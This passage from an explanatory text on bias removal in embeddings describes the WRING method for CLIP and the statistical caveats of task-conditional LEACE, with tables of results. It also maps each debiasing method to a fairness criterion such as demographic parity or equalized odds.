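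He et al. had decided in advance to test the improvement over all 85 pairs, but it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The correction raised the p-values for the four pretrained models from 0.014–0.039 to 0.056–0.109. Most of the pairs have a weak association, where the theory predicts little benefit. There is good evidence that the method helps when the association is strong, but it comes mainly from one medical dataset and about 28 pairs of photograph labels.

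### WRING: replacing what projection removes

Task-conditional LEACE protects a task that the developer has named and labeled, but an edit can also disturb biases that nobody has labeled. *Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in CLIP, a type of model that embeds images and text in the same space. A search uses cosine similarity to compare a query such as "a photo of a dog" with each image.

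As with word vectors, projection makes the remaining components count for more in cosine similarity. If another concept is perpendicular to the removed directions, projection multiplies the query's bias on that concept by

‖v‖/‖v − Pv‖

where v is the query's vector, Pv is the part that projection removes, and the double bars mean length. This factor is greater than 1 whenever the projection removes anything. If the concepts are not perpendicular, a second term can increase or reduce the bias.

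WRING subtracts Pv and adds a vector of the same length that is equally similar to every group. To find its direction, let the columns of a matrix A be the groups' unit vectors. The vector

A(AᵀA)⁻¹**1**

where **1** is a column of ones, has a dot product of 1 with each of them. WRING rescales it to the length of Pv and adds it to v − Pv. The query keeps its original length and its similarity to anything perpendicular to the group vectors.

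In an invented example, the first two entries of a query's vector are its similarity to male and female images, the third is its similarity to images of old people, and the fourth covers everything else:

| Edit | Male | Female | Old | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Projection and rescaling | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| WRING | 0.424 | 0.424 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Both edits remove the preference for male images, but projection increases the similarity to "old" by 25%.

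This argument does not fully explain changes in search results. If a developer edits only the query, rescaling it multiplies its similarity to every image by the same factor, so rescaling does not change the ranking. Projection can still change the ranking, because removing gender gives the other concepts more influence over it. Rescaling matters more when a system compares several edited queries with one image, since each query may have a different factor.

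Gerych and colleagues tested three CLIP models on photographs of people, dogs and clothing. They debiased one concept, such as gender, and measured how much the bias on another, such as race, changed among the top search results. WRING changed the other bias much less than projection did, while still reducing the targeted one. Because their measure treats increases and decreases in the other bias the same way, it shows that projection has larger side effects, but not how often they are harmful.

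They also tested hair-color recognition on CelebA after debiasing gender. The table shows gaps in accuracy between groups, in percentage points.

| Attribute | No edit | Projection | WRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (targeted) | 17.0 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| Age | 1.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Skin tone | 5.3 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Nose shape | 5.0 | 7.3 | 5.2 |

WRING did better than projection on gender, age and nose shape. It did worse on skin tone, where it had the side effect of widening the original gap by 3.6 points. A trained alternative, FairerCLIP, raised accuracy for the worst-off gender group to 84.8%, compared with 80.6% for WRING and 72.8% without an edit. But it also widened the gaps for the three other attributes to about 13 points.

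WRING also does not guarantee linear guardedness. The length of the replacement vector depends on how strongly the original vector pointed toward the groups. If this strength differs on average between men and women, a linear probe can use the difference to predict gender.

### Which fairness criterion each method serves

| Method | What it makes equal or perpendicular | Closest fairness criterion |
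|---|---|---|
| Mean projection, LEACE, SPLINCE | The groups' average linear scores overall | Demographic parity |
| Task-conditional LEACE | The groups' average linear scores among people with the same true label | Equalized odds |
| WRING | A query's similarity to each group | Demographic parity in search results |
| OSCaR, ISR | The directions of two chosen concepts | Neither |

OSCaR and ISR suit applications that need gender for some purposes, such as interpreting pronouns, but should not associate it with occupation. Neither method equalizes scores between groups of people.

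The matches in the table are approximate because equal averages do not ensure equal decisions. In the example with 20 places, the selections made after each version of LEACE fail the four-fifths rule, but in opposite directions. A developer who needs equal selection rates or equal error rates has to check the actual decisions and may have to adjust the thresholds.

The choice between the criteria depends on whether the difference between the groups is legitimate. This is a value judgment that measuring the representations cannot settle. If supervisors who favored group 1 supplied the labels, for example, task-conditional LEACE carries their favoritism into the new decisions.
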